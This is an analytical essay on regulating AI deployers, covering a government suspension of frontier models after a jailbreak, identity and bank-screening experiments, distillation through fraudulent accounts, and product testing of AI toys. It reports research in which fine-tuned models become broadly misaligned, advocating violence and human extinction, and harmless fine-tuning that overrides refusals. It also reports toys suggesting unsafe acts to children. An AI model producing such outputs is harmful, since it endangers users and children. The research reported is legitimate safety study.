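The proposed cloud rule would not have solved this. Under that rule, a seller would have learned whether an account holder was a "U.S. person", a category that includes anyone located in the United States, but Commerce's order depended on the nationality of each individual who used the models. If Bramble's bear had been running on Fable 5, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of the children talking to the bear. The bear would have stopped working that evening through no fault of Bramble's, at least until Bramble switched to another Claude model, which the order did not affect. Greenberg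 Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later learned that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

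Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models it tested, and the government published no evidence to compare with Anthropic's. If the result is right, shutting down Fable 5 did very little to hinder attackers, because they could have used a model that was still on sale.

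The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards), and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic presented these as its own commitments, and the public can't tell which of them, if any, the government required before lifting the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that the two sides had worked on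 Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Bove reports.

### GPT-5.6 and its first customers

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

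OpenAI complied on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies got access and that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says more mildly that access went to a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The government is vetting deployers if it approves the names, but may not be if it only receives them. Axios also reports that OpenAI had not expected the government to have to approve each customer, which supports the stronger reading.

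OpenAI objected in the same announcement that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI accepted the process because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release. The government gave its approval on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

This was stricter for deployers than any provider's programme. OpenAI's trusted-access scheme for cybersecurity had an application form and some stated requirements, but nobody published criteria for becoming one of the 20 companies. The limits also covered all three versions of GPT-5.6, including a cheap one meant for ordinary work, so even a firm that only wanted to summarise invoices had to wait.

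### Licensing without a licence

The administration finished its voluntary framework around the beginning of August but did not publish it. The framework left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). On 1 September Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarianism, asked a federal court to order the release of records about the framework's terms, its legal basis and the companies involved. It argued that the June order had called for classifying only the method of testing models, and that private companies had apparently already seen the rest. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the framework was still secret on 10 September.

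In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

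Conner made the full argument in his earlier article for the Center for American Progress. He thinks the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one created it. The government sets the standards, influences who gets early access and decides when a general release can go ahead. Participation is formally voluntary, but OpenAI had good reason to agree to its request, which came less than two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline.

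Some people on the right agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, describes the system as involuntary preapproval and says that nobody, not even the administration, knows the requirements. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the news site Transformer, goes further, calling the Fable order the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release.

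The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reads the June order itself as stopping short of a licence, and notes that developers may decline to take part. That is an accurate description of the text, but in practice the arrangement had the main features of a licence. OpenAI waited for permission, its limited release came with conditions, and Anthropic could no longer sell a model that was already on the market. If anything, the term "de facto licensing" is generous, because the companies lacked the protection a licence normally gives its holder, such as known terms and a procedure for revoking it.

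In the administration's favour, it acted quickly, since both companies waited less than three weeks. It may also have had classified information that justified its caution, and Conner himself accepts that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell a sensible precaution from a misunderstanding or retaliation. This harms even a well-meaning government, because it cannot show that it would have treated another company the same way.

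### What a statute would change

Anthropic and OpenAI both objected more to the process than to government involvement. In its statement on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. OpenAI asked for a process that it could repeat with future models. Both companies want predictable launches, so they aren't neutral, but the events of June suggest several problems that a statute could fix.

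A government agency could start by defining what counts as dangerous. After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a technique by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the technique in Amazon's report would have scored low on the first criterion. The agency could consult on a scale and publish the result, but it shouldn't simply adopt one written by the companies it regulates.

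A duty to give reasons would have made the biggest difference to the argument over Fable 5. Engineers can quickly test whether other models could find the same vulnerabilities. If the letter had described the technique, Anthropic could have sent its test results to Commerce within days, and the two sides could have argued about those. Some evidence would have to stay secret, but a judge can examine classified material in private.

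Deadlines would also help. The June order allows up to 30 days of government access but has no rule for what happens if officials still have concerns after that. A statute could treat silence as consent, so that an agency had to make a decision and defend it. It could also make emergency orders expire, for example by ending a suspension after ten days unless a court extended it. Under that rule, the government could still have acted against Fable 5 on a Friday evening, but it would have had to justify itself before the end of June.

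An appeal requires a court with the power to hear it, but Congress has exempted most decisions under the export-control statute from the ordinary law on judicial review. This made the statute convenient for the government but bad for Anthropic. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts whenever an administration restricts a model under any authority, and perhaps to give itself the power to overrule the restriction. Free-speech protections may also be necessary. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends them for any system that licenses model weights, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

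If only providers could appeal, their customers would be left out, even though thousands of businesses may depend on a model that the government suspends. Giving all of them a hearing would be impractical, but a statute could require notice where that was safe, or let them keep running existing products while the dispute continued.

None of this fully answers the James Madison Institute's objection. A statute would make the power permanent, and a future administration could appoint people who applied good criteria in bad faith. But the Fable order shows that officials can use this power even without a licensing law. They relied on a law meant for something else, with fewer safeguards than a licensing law would probably have had.

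The American events are weaker evidence about vetting ordinary deployers. Officials were worried about hacking, not about who should be allowed to sell a talking toy, and they were dealing with two of the most prominent companies in the country, one of which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. An agency that vetted makers of children's products would handle many small, similar applications and would have little reason to hold a grudge against a company the size of Bramble. If it did treat some applicants unfairly, they could compare its published decisions. It would be more likely to work slowly and to approve anyone who filled in the forms correctly.

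## Whether checks on applicants keep harmful firms out

A check that passes everyone who fills in the forms correctly keeps out few harmful firms, whoever runs it. The best evidence on how often checks fail in this way comes from finance, where governments have for decades required banks and similar businesses to examine their customers. Researchers have tested those businesses by approaching them as customers.

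### Buying an untraceable company

A shell company exists in law but has no staff and makes nothing. Most are legitimate, but a company whose owner nobody can trace is useful for laundering money or paying bribes. Under rules set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, authorities should be able to find the owner. In practice they depend on the firms that set up companies for clients, because if those firms don't collect identity documents, the police have none to recover.

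In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies ask their customers for identity documents. They posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company confidentially, and most asked which identity documents they would need.

The researchers chose at random which customer's email each firm received, so a consistent difference in the replies must come from the customer's profile. The baseline customer came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. The corruption-risk customer came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and advised on government purchasing. The terrorism-risk customer was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.

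A firm complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. Of all the replies, 48% failed to ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. One firm told a customer with the terrorism profile that it could form the company anonymously for an extra $25. The main international sample produced these results, as shares of all emails sent:

| What the firm did | Baseline | Corruption risk | Terrorism risk |
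|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a company without any ID | 8.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| Asked for some ID, but not certified | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Asked for certified ID | 18.9% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| Refused | 11.1% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Did not reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% |

The apparently corrupt consultant could get an untraceable company as easily as the Danish applicant. Firms were more careful with applicants who seemed linked to terrorism, but mostly by not replying. To find out whether the firms that didn't reply were being cautious, the researchers wrote again to those that had never answered, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that email too, so most of the failures to reply had nothing to do with risk. The additional failures to reply to the terrorism profile probably did reflect caution, since only the profile had changed.

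A harmful customer needs to find only one firm that fails to check. At these rates, somebody with the corruption profile would have to approach about 11 firms to be offered a company without showing any ID. The number averaged about 25 in tax havens and eight in developed countries, which surprised the researchers because rich countries had long accused tax havens of lax regulation.

The best results came from countries that regulated company-formation firms, several of which had near-perfect records. The United States did not license such firms, and 41.5% of those that replied in the separate American sample asked for no documents. Firms seem to respond more to a tax authority that might act against them than to an international standard. Mentioning the FATF's rules to American firms made little difference, but when the email mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service enforced disclosure,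 the share of emails that produced an offer without ID fell from 11.1% to 7.6%.

AI providers have the same conflict of interest as these firms, because the customers they check also pay them. In the international sample, offering a premium for confidentiality reduced the share of firms that asked for certified ID from 18.9% to 14.2%, but did not increase offers that required no ID.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which many countries tightened their rules. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that offers without ID rose from 8.7% to 10% of emails, while requests for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two samples contained different firms, so this may not be a real decline, but it is hard to see any improvement. One popular reform was to create public registers of company owners, but these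 often recorded names without checking them. Britain's register listed a Jesus Christ living in "Heaven". A form that asks Bramble to declare its purpose would be about as reliable if nobody checked the answer against other information.

### The same test on banks

Banks ought to do better, because regulators watch them closely and have fined some of them billions of dollars. For *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) incorporated real companies around the world and asked roughly 5,000 banks to open accounts for these companies. Their assistants used their own names and gave accurate information about the business, but did not mention the study. They sent 15,563 emails and got replies to 22.7%.

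Companies from Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk baseline. Others came from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, to suggest corruption, or from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles, known as tax havens. A Pakistani entity suggested a risk of terrorist financing. Some emails insisted that the owner's identity stay secret. Banks are meant to apply more scrutiny to riskier customers, and 116 scholars whom the researchers surveyed expected large differences.

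The differences were small. Pakistan and the demand for secrecy led to more refusals, but banks didn't examine risky customers more thoroughly. They tended either to turn a customer away or to follow the usual procedure. The size of the customer's business, $500,000 or $30 million, made no significant difference. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) conclude in *Banking bad?* that banks "only marginally differentiated" between high-risk and low-risk companies, if they did so at all. The abstract in their *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* is slightly more favourable, calling the banks "moderately responsive to risk".

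ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that about a third of the banks' replies that asked for identification did not specify that the documents had to identify the company's real owner. A passport from the employee who sent the email might have been enough, which would have let the owner stay hidden.

The researchers attribute this to the way large organisations turn difficult decisions into routines. Asking for a passport is easy to put on a checklist, but working out whether its holder really controls the company requires judgement. The FATF's president complained in 2021 that supervisors and compliance officers make sure the forms are correct but "don't focus on the real risks". When Britain's financial regulator surveyed banks in 2011, more than half had failed to carry out the extra checks required for high-risk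 customers, and some explained this by saying the customers were "very nice".

This is a bigger problem for a fitness test than for an identity check. A provider that processes thousands of applications can probably collect company numbers and passports, but it will find it much harder to keep asking whether each applicant is competent. The test could easily be reduced to Bramble ticking a box that says "We have a child-safety plan".

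Both experiments recorded what sellers asked for by email before anyone opened an account or bought a company, and some firms might have asked for more documents later. Neither experiment measured whether customers who got through went on to commit crimes, so the results show that screening is often poor but not how much harm better screening would prevent. PIRG's sign-up test of five AI companies used a similar method, but with only one profile. Sending providers matched applications, some for an invoice reader and some for a toddler's toy, would show whether they treat risky deployers differently.

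### How much criminal money the rules stop

Another way to judge checks is by their results. *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) estimates that the world's rules against money laundering affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what authorities recover. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Pol as putting criminal proceeds at about $3 trillion a year, the amount intercepted at about $3 billion, and the cost to banks and other businesses at more than $300 billion. The post argues that governments should scrap the main laws against money laundering.

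Pol admits that the data are poor and that the findings "cannot be definitive". The estimate of the total could be badly wrong because criminals don't publish accounts. But it would have to be ten times too high for $3 billion to be even 1% of the actual total.

The stronger objection is that the amount of money authorities seize isn't a good measure of what anti-money-laundering (AML) rules achieve. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) cites six Dutch investigations of brokers who moved drug money to Colombia. Moving the cash cost 10–15% of its value, compared with perhaps 0.5% for a bank transfer. According to the post, this extra cost works like a tax on crime, even when nobody confiscates anything.

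If every criminal paid an extra 10% of their proceeds, the total would be $300 billion a year on Pol's estimate of those proceeds. That is a hundred times the amount seized and about as much as honest businesses spend on compliance. Six cases are too few to show that most criminals pay close to 10% extra, and the study of those cases did not conclude that the rules work. One of the blog's readers also pointed out that the fees go to other criminals. Still, the calculation shows that an interception rate could leave out a large cost to criminals.

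Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, take a position between the two. They consider the American system an "obvious improvement" on having no rules, but think it falls far short of what is possible. This seems the most reasonable view. If banks asked no questions, criminals would presumably use them much more. That supports having some check on deployers, but not spending whatever a thorough one would cost.

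### Why a refusal rate is a poor measure

Financial regulators such as the FCA can count the applications they refuse, the permissions they revoke, and the applications that firms withdraw. None of these figures measures how much harm was prevented, though high numbers may suggest that a regulator is tough.

A refused firm never does the business it applied to do, so nobody finds out whether it would have hurt anyone. A firm may withdraw its application because the regulator has found something embarrassing, or because its funding fell through. A regulator that revokes a licence may have caught a dangerous firm, but that firm had already passed the entry check. RT, for example, had been broadcasting in Britain for years before Ofcom revoked its licences.

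A worse check can even have a higher refusal rate. Suppose 10,000 firms applied, 100 of them harmful, and a regulator refused one in ten at random. It would refuse about 1,000 firms, only about ten of them harmful. A careful examiner who refused 300 firms, 60 of them harmful, would keep out six times as many harmful firms with less than a third of the refusals.

A regulator could learn more by comparing examiners. If it assigned applications at random, lenient examiners would admit some firms that strict ones would have rejected. The regulator could then track how many of those firms caused harm. AI providers could do the same more quickly, because they would see the traffic of the firms they admitted.

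### Anthropic's 24,000 fraudulent accounts

AI companies have published little evidence about entry checks that failed, but Anthropic has described one large case. The company does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

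The laboratories were practising distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects that a competitor can use it to copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

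Anthropic competes with all three companies and used the case to argue for export controls, so it isn't a neutral source. It says it identified each laboratory with high confidence from technical records, in some cases with help from industry partners. It also traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Outsiders can't check most of this, but the number of accounts is less open to dispute than who was behind them.

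Identity checks would have made the operation more expensive. Under OpenAI's limit of one account or organisation per person, 24,000 accounts would have needed 24,000 people with physical IDs. Recruiting them at $100 each would have cost $2.4 million, or about 15 cents an exchange. That might stop a small fraudster, but a well-funded laboratory could consider it worth paying. Finding new people would also take time, so a ban would interrupt the work for longer.

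Business verification could have exposed companies that didn't exist or whose stated activities made no sense. It would have been less useful against a real company acting for somebody else, the weakness seen in the bank experiment. A fitness test would have added little, because the problem was that Anthropic didn't know who its customers were. If the laboratories had applied under their own names, Anthropic would have rejected them without needing to judge their competence.

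Anthropic's monitoring eventually found the accounts through patterns across many of them. They averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a reviewer who looked at only one might have seen nothing strange. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But by the time Anthropic had stopped all three campaigns, the laboratories had millions of answers, which banning their accounts could not recover.

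Anthropic has since improved its detection systems and shared information with other AI companies and cloud providers. Although it could already monitor all of this traffic, it also decided that it needed better checks on applicants. It tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the categories fraudsters had exploited most.

### Refused firms can go elsewhere

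Anthropic says the laboratories got access through unofficial resellers. One network of these resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. A provider that verifies only its direct customers may therefore vet a reseller without learning anything about the business that uses the model. This may also explain why OpenAI could not find Alilo, the maker of the talking bunny, among its customers.

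Authorised resellers are easier to deal with, because a provider can require them by contract to check their own customers. But the history of money-laundering regulation suggests that somebody must also check the resellers. Judge and Kashyap describe how American lawmakers first concentrated on banks, then realised that closer scrutiny of banks could push dirty money into other businesses, such as money transmitters. Congress extended and standardised those businesses' duties in 1994. But the Internal Revenue Service supervises them much less effectively than banking regulators supervise banks, and these businesses seem to comply less well than banks do. If providers had to vet deployers and resellers didn't, the least careful reseller would probably attract the customers that everyone else had refused.

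A firm that a provider refuses can also use an open-weight model instead. Downloading one requires no account, so nobody can vet the firm or suspend it later. Many ordinary businesses already use such models. In November 2026 the cybersecurity news site The Record described a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs found that American startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk.

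Deployers now lose less when a provider refuses them. A firm that wants to attack computer systems may lose a lot if it has to use a weaker model, but a toy maker may lose very little, because a toy bear can chat about dinosaurs without the best model. Vetting by providers is therefore likely to work least well for products whose harm comes from carelessness rather than advanced capabilities. A rule that applied to the toy itself, whatever model it used, would avoid this problem.

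### Counting the mistakes

An illustration helps to show what is at stake. Suppose 10,000 firms apply to a provider and 100 of them are harmful. A check stops 70% of the harmful firms and wrongly refuses 3% of the others. It stops 70 harmful firms, admits 30, and refuses 297 honest ones. The results change a great deal with the assumptions:

| Illustrative case | Harmful firms stopped | Harmful firms admitted | Honest firms refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
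|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 70 | 30 | 297 | 19% |
| Looser check: stops 30%, wrongly refuses 1% | 30 | 70 | 99 | 23% |
| Stricter check: stops 90%, wrongly refuses 15% | 90 | 10 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Riskier trade: 1,000 of the 10,000 are harmful | 700 | 300 | 270 | 72% |

Compared with the starting case, the stricter check stops 20 more harmful firms but refuses 1,188 more honest ones, or about 59 for each extra harmful firm stopped. In the riskier trade, the original check stops ten times as many harmful firms with slightly fewer mistakes. This again favours limiting demanding checks to products with a high rate of serious failures.

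These figures assume that there is only one provider. If five providers each stopped 70% of harmful applicants, and their mistakes were unrelated, about 83 of the 100 harmful firms would get past at least one provider by applying to all five. The providers would probably miss many of the same firms, though, so the number that got in would be between 30 and 83. A shared list of refused applicants would reduce that number, but it would also spread any provider's mistake about an honest firm to the other four.

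One way to compare vetting with monitoring is to count the total months that harmful firms operate. Suppose monitoring catches a fifth of the remaining harmful firms each month. A harmful firm then lasts five months on average, so 100 of them operate for a total of 500 months. If vetting stops 70 of them before they start, the other 30 operate for a total of 150 months. The provider could get the same result without vetting if its monitoring caught two-thirds of the remaining harmful firms each month.

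Vetting in this example prevents 350 months of harmful operation and turns away 297 honest firms, or a little over one month prevented for each honest firm refused. That trade-off would be bad if the harmful firms were selling invoice readers that make mistakes, but it could be good if they were selling toys that taught children to light fires. Monitoring can also penalise honest firms. If it wrongly suspended one in a thousand each month, it would suspend nearly 120 in a year. But a suspended firm can support its appeal with a record of actual use, whereas a refused applicant can offer only promises about what it will do.

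Vetting looks worse if some refused firms move to open-weight models or careless resellers. Let s be the share that move, and let k be how harmful their products are there compared with how harmful they would have been under the original provider. A firm that monitoring expels can move in the same way, so vetting mainly changes what happens during the five months before monitoring would have caught the firm. The harm that vetting prevents falls from 350 months to

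350(1 − sk)

If half the refused firms move to another provider and their products are equally harmful, vetting prevents 175 months of harm. If half move and their products become twice as harmful because the new model has weaker safeguards, vetting prevents none. If more firms move, or their products become more harmful still, vetting increases total harm. Nobody has reliable figures for the share of firms that move (s) or the relative harm of their products afterwards (k), and both probably differ by product. A toy maker could switch models easily, while someone who needed the strongest hacking model might have no alternative.

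Counting months doesn't work when a capability's first use does most of the damage. If a firm needs only one afternoon with a model to design a dangerous pathogen, a check that stops 70% of such firms is worth having even if it also stops many honest ones.

### Deterrence and later enforcement

Defenders of checks can reply that all these calculations count only the firms that apply. Some harmful firms won't apply if they have to name their owners. Suppose the check in the example deters 40 of the 100 harmful firms. Of the 60 that still apply, it stops 42 and admits 18. The provider's records would show 42 harmful firms stopped instead of 70, so the check would look less effective even though it admitted 18 harmful firms instead of 30.

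The number of applicants a provider refuses doesn't show whether its check works, because the provider can claim that many refusals mean the check catches harmful firms and that few mean it deters them from applying. A provider could test the check by introducing it for a random half of new customers in a low-risk category and comparing how many in each half it later had to suspend. The test would also show how many honest firms gave up before finishing the form.

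The better defence is that an identity check helps people trace who was responsible after harm occurs, so it doesn't have to predict the harm. A formation firm keeps a certified copy of a client's passport so that the police can later find out who controlled the company, even though the passport doesn't show whether the client is a criminal. Similarly, OpenAI couldn't learn from Bramble's company number how the bear talks to children. But if the bear hurt a child, OpenAI would know whom to contact, and a regulator or the child's parents would know whom to sue.

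Verified records would also make bans like the one on FoloToy harder to evade. If a firm has signed a statement of purpose, the provider can suspend it for lying without having to prove that its product is dangerous.

These benefits depend on recording the right person. A passport from an employee or a hired director leads the police to somebody who may know nothing, and a correct name is of limited use if that person lives where no court will act. But the check can be quite cheap. A provider that verified Bramble's owners and directors would get most of the benefit for later enforcement without deciding whether they were fit to sell toys, and it would have little reason to refuse the 297 honest firms.

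## Whether harm comes from unfit deployers or from unsafe products

A provider that has verified Bramble's owners still doesn't know how the bear talks to children. A fitness test involves closer scrutiny of the owners and managers, but that helps only if a firm's character or competence predicts what its product does. FoloToy's case is a reason not to assume this, since the company sold a bear that explained how to light matches and, a month later, one that didn't.

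Some deployers mean to do harm. A company might sell a talking toy to record families and sell the recordings. Others are careless, and put a general chatbot into a toy bear with three lines of instructions after testing it for an afternoon. But a model can also surprise a careful deployer. Bramble might tune a model on 800 gentle bedtime stories, check that it tells stories well, and not realise that it has become more likely to answer questions about knives.

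| Source of harm | Checks on the applicant that could help | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious deployer | Identity and ownership checks, which make a ban stick, and a fitness test that finds a bad record | Anyone with a clean record or a respectable front |
| A careless deployer | A declared purpose, which lets the provider apply stricter rules, and a fitness test that asks who tests the product | A firm with good paperwork and poor habits |
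| A careful deployer whom the model surprises | Almost none, because the firm would honestly pass them all | The fault itself, which shows only in the model's behaviour |

A licence could help with unexpected harms if it carried conditions, such as retesting the product after every change. A deployer's character matters most when the deployer is malicious, but malicious deployers are also the most likely to lie about it. Product testing doesn't stop them either, because they can rewrite the prompt afterwards. They therefore have to be caught mainly through identity checks and monitoring, and the dispute over whether to judge firms or products is about carelessness and unexpected harms.

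### Emergent misalignment

Training a model to do one narrow thing badly can unexpectedly make it misbehave in unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

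The model didn't misbehave most of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the best-known rate, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. A better estimate is the 6% rate on 48 questions chosen in advance, which is still high for a product used by thousands of people.

The control experiments matter for deployers because they show that the effect depended on both the flawed code and the context in which the model learned to write it. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the data presented it as educational.

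OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) then reported the same result from training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, ordinary GPT-4o listed freelance work first, while a version trained on wrong car advice listed robbing a bank first. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

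Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for an explanation in GPT-4o's internal activity. They found a pattern that is strongest when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters, and that grows stronger after training on bad advice. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the tuned models behave better. They propose that a model can learn to give bad advice by imitating the sort of character who would give it, and that such a character behaves badly in other ways too.

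A deployer would need quite a lot of bad data to cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers and saw mild misalignment once a quarter of the health answers, or three-quarters of the code answers, were wrong. Ordinary data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The damage was also easy to repair, as further training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misbehaviour in the model trained on insecure code.

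Later findings differ on which models are vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open models on insecure code, only two misbehaved consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between size and vulnerability. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Llama-3.3-70B 0.306, but the two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 0.079 and 0.001. Models trained on good answers to the same questions stayed near zero.

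Newer models may not be immune. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and they suspect their tuning method had less effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual design. A deployer can't yet tell from a model's size or age how tuning will affect it.

Emergent misalignment is nevertheless a weaker example than it first appears of harm that surprises a firm through no fault of its own. A firm with accurate training data faces little risk from it. A toy maker that tuned a model on unchecked health advice from the internet might be surprised by the result, but it would have been careless, and an examiner who asked where the data came from might have caught this.

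### When harmless training weakens safety

A deployer can do nothing obviously wrong and still weaken a model's safeguards. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 100 ordinary, harmless examples. Its rate of compliance with a standard set of harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. A similar Qwen model's rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

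The training method made a large difference. With LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, the Llama model complied with only 2.4% of the requests. Microsoft uses LoRA, so the higher figure probably overstates the risk when a business tunes a model on a few examples through a service like Microsoft's. But the protection weakened as the training data grew. After LoRA training on 5,000 harmless examples, the Llama model complied with 44.8% of harmful requests and the Qwen model complied with 9.1%.

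The tuned models could still recognise harmful requests. Guo and colleagues found that the signal to refuse was still present inside the Llama model, but that a stronger signal to comply overrode it in the last layers. This may explain why ten examples of proper refusals were enough to bring compliance back to zero after the 100-example training.

The same problem appears in medical models, which people might actually use. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two medical models with the general Qwen3 models they derive from. The smaller medical model scored 4.50 for safety against 5.60 for the original, and the larger one 4.85 against 6.40. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe after medical training, while UltraMedical became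 safer. Developers can evidently preserve safety during medical training, but only if they make a deliberate effort.

This effect is well established in small and medium-sized open models. It's less clear how far it applies to the best commercial models, most of which deployers can no longer tune. By ending its tuning service, OpenAI will prevent more of these accidents on its own models than it would have by vetting its tuning customers. Deployers who tune open-weight models are the most exposed, and no provider can vet them.

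### Common Sense Media's toy tests

A product can also surprise its maker without any fine-tuning. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) reports tests of three popular toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, which their makers sell as companions that help children learn. Researchers set up accounts for children aged 6 to 13, asked prepared questions and played freely. All three toys had guardrails around sensitive topics, but the researchers judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children, including material about drugs and self-harm, risky advice and unsafe role play.

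One exchange shows why guardrails miss some dangerous answers. A tester using an eight-year-old's account told Miko 3 that they liked jumping off their bunk bed and asked where else they could jump from. The toy suggested a tree, a bench, "your roof, or a window", and added a reminder to be safe. The answer is dangerous because a child asked, but the question doesn't concern a forbidden topic, so a filter that looks for violence or sex could easily let the answer through.

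The group gives the 27% figure without saying how many outputs it judged or how each toy did. The average would be 27% if every toy had that rate, but also if two had rates of 5% and the third 71%. The researchers chose some questions to probe for weaknesses, so a child in ordinary play might hear unsuitable answers much less often. They also judged suitability by the group's own standard. The report does not name the underlying models, so readers cannot tell from it whether a bad answer was due to the toy maker's instructions, its filters or the provider's model.

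Common Sense Media also polled parents. Of those whose children used AI toys, only 4% said the toy had said something inappropriate, though 33% weren't sure. The group concludes from this that parents miss most of the problems. That may well be true, but the poll result is a share of parents and the test result is a share of answers to researchers, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

Even with these limits, the result reflects on the makers. If a toy gives an unsuitable answer to 27% of such questions, and each answer is independent, ten questions will expose at least one failure about 96% of the time (1 − 0.73¹⁰). The makers could have run that test in an afternoon. They must have skipped such questions, accepted the answers or had a different idea of what suits a child. An examiner assessing the firms' fitness might have found all three competent after seeing that each had guardrails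 and a parents' app.

### Testing the product

Providers already test some of the models their customers customise. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company checks every fine-tuned model. Microsoft screens the training data, stops the job if any content exceeds a set severity level, and then tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. Both steps are useful because screening the data alone is not enough to stop a customer who tunes a model maliciously.

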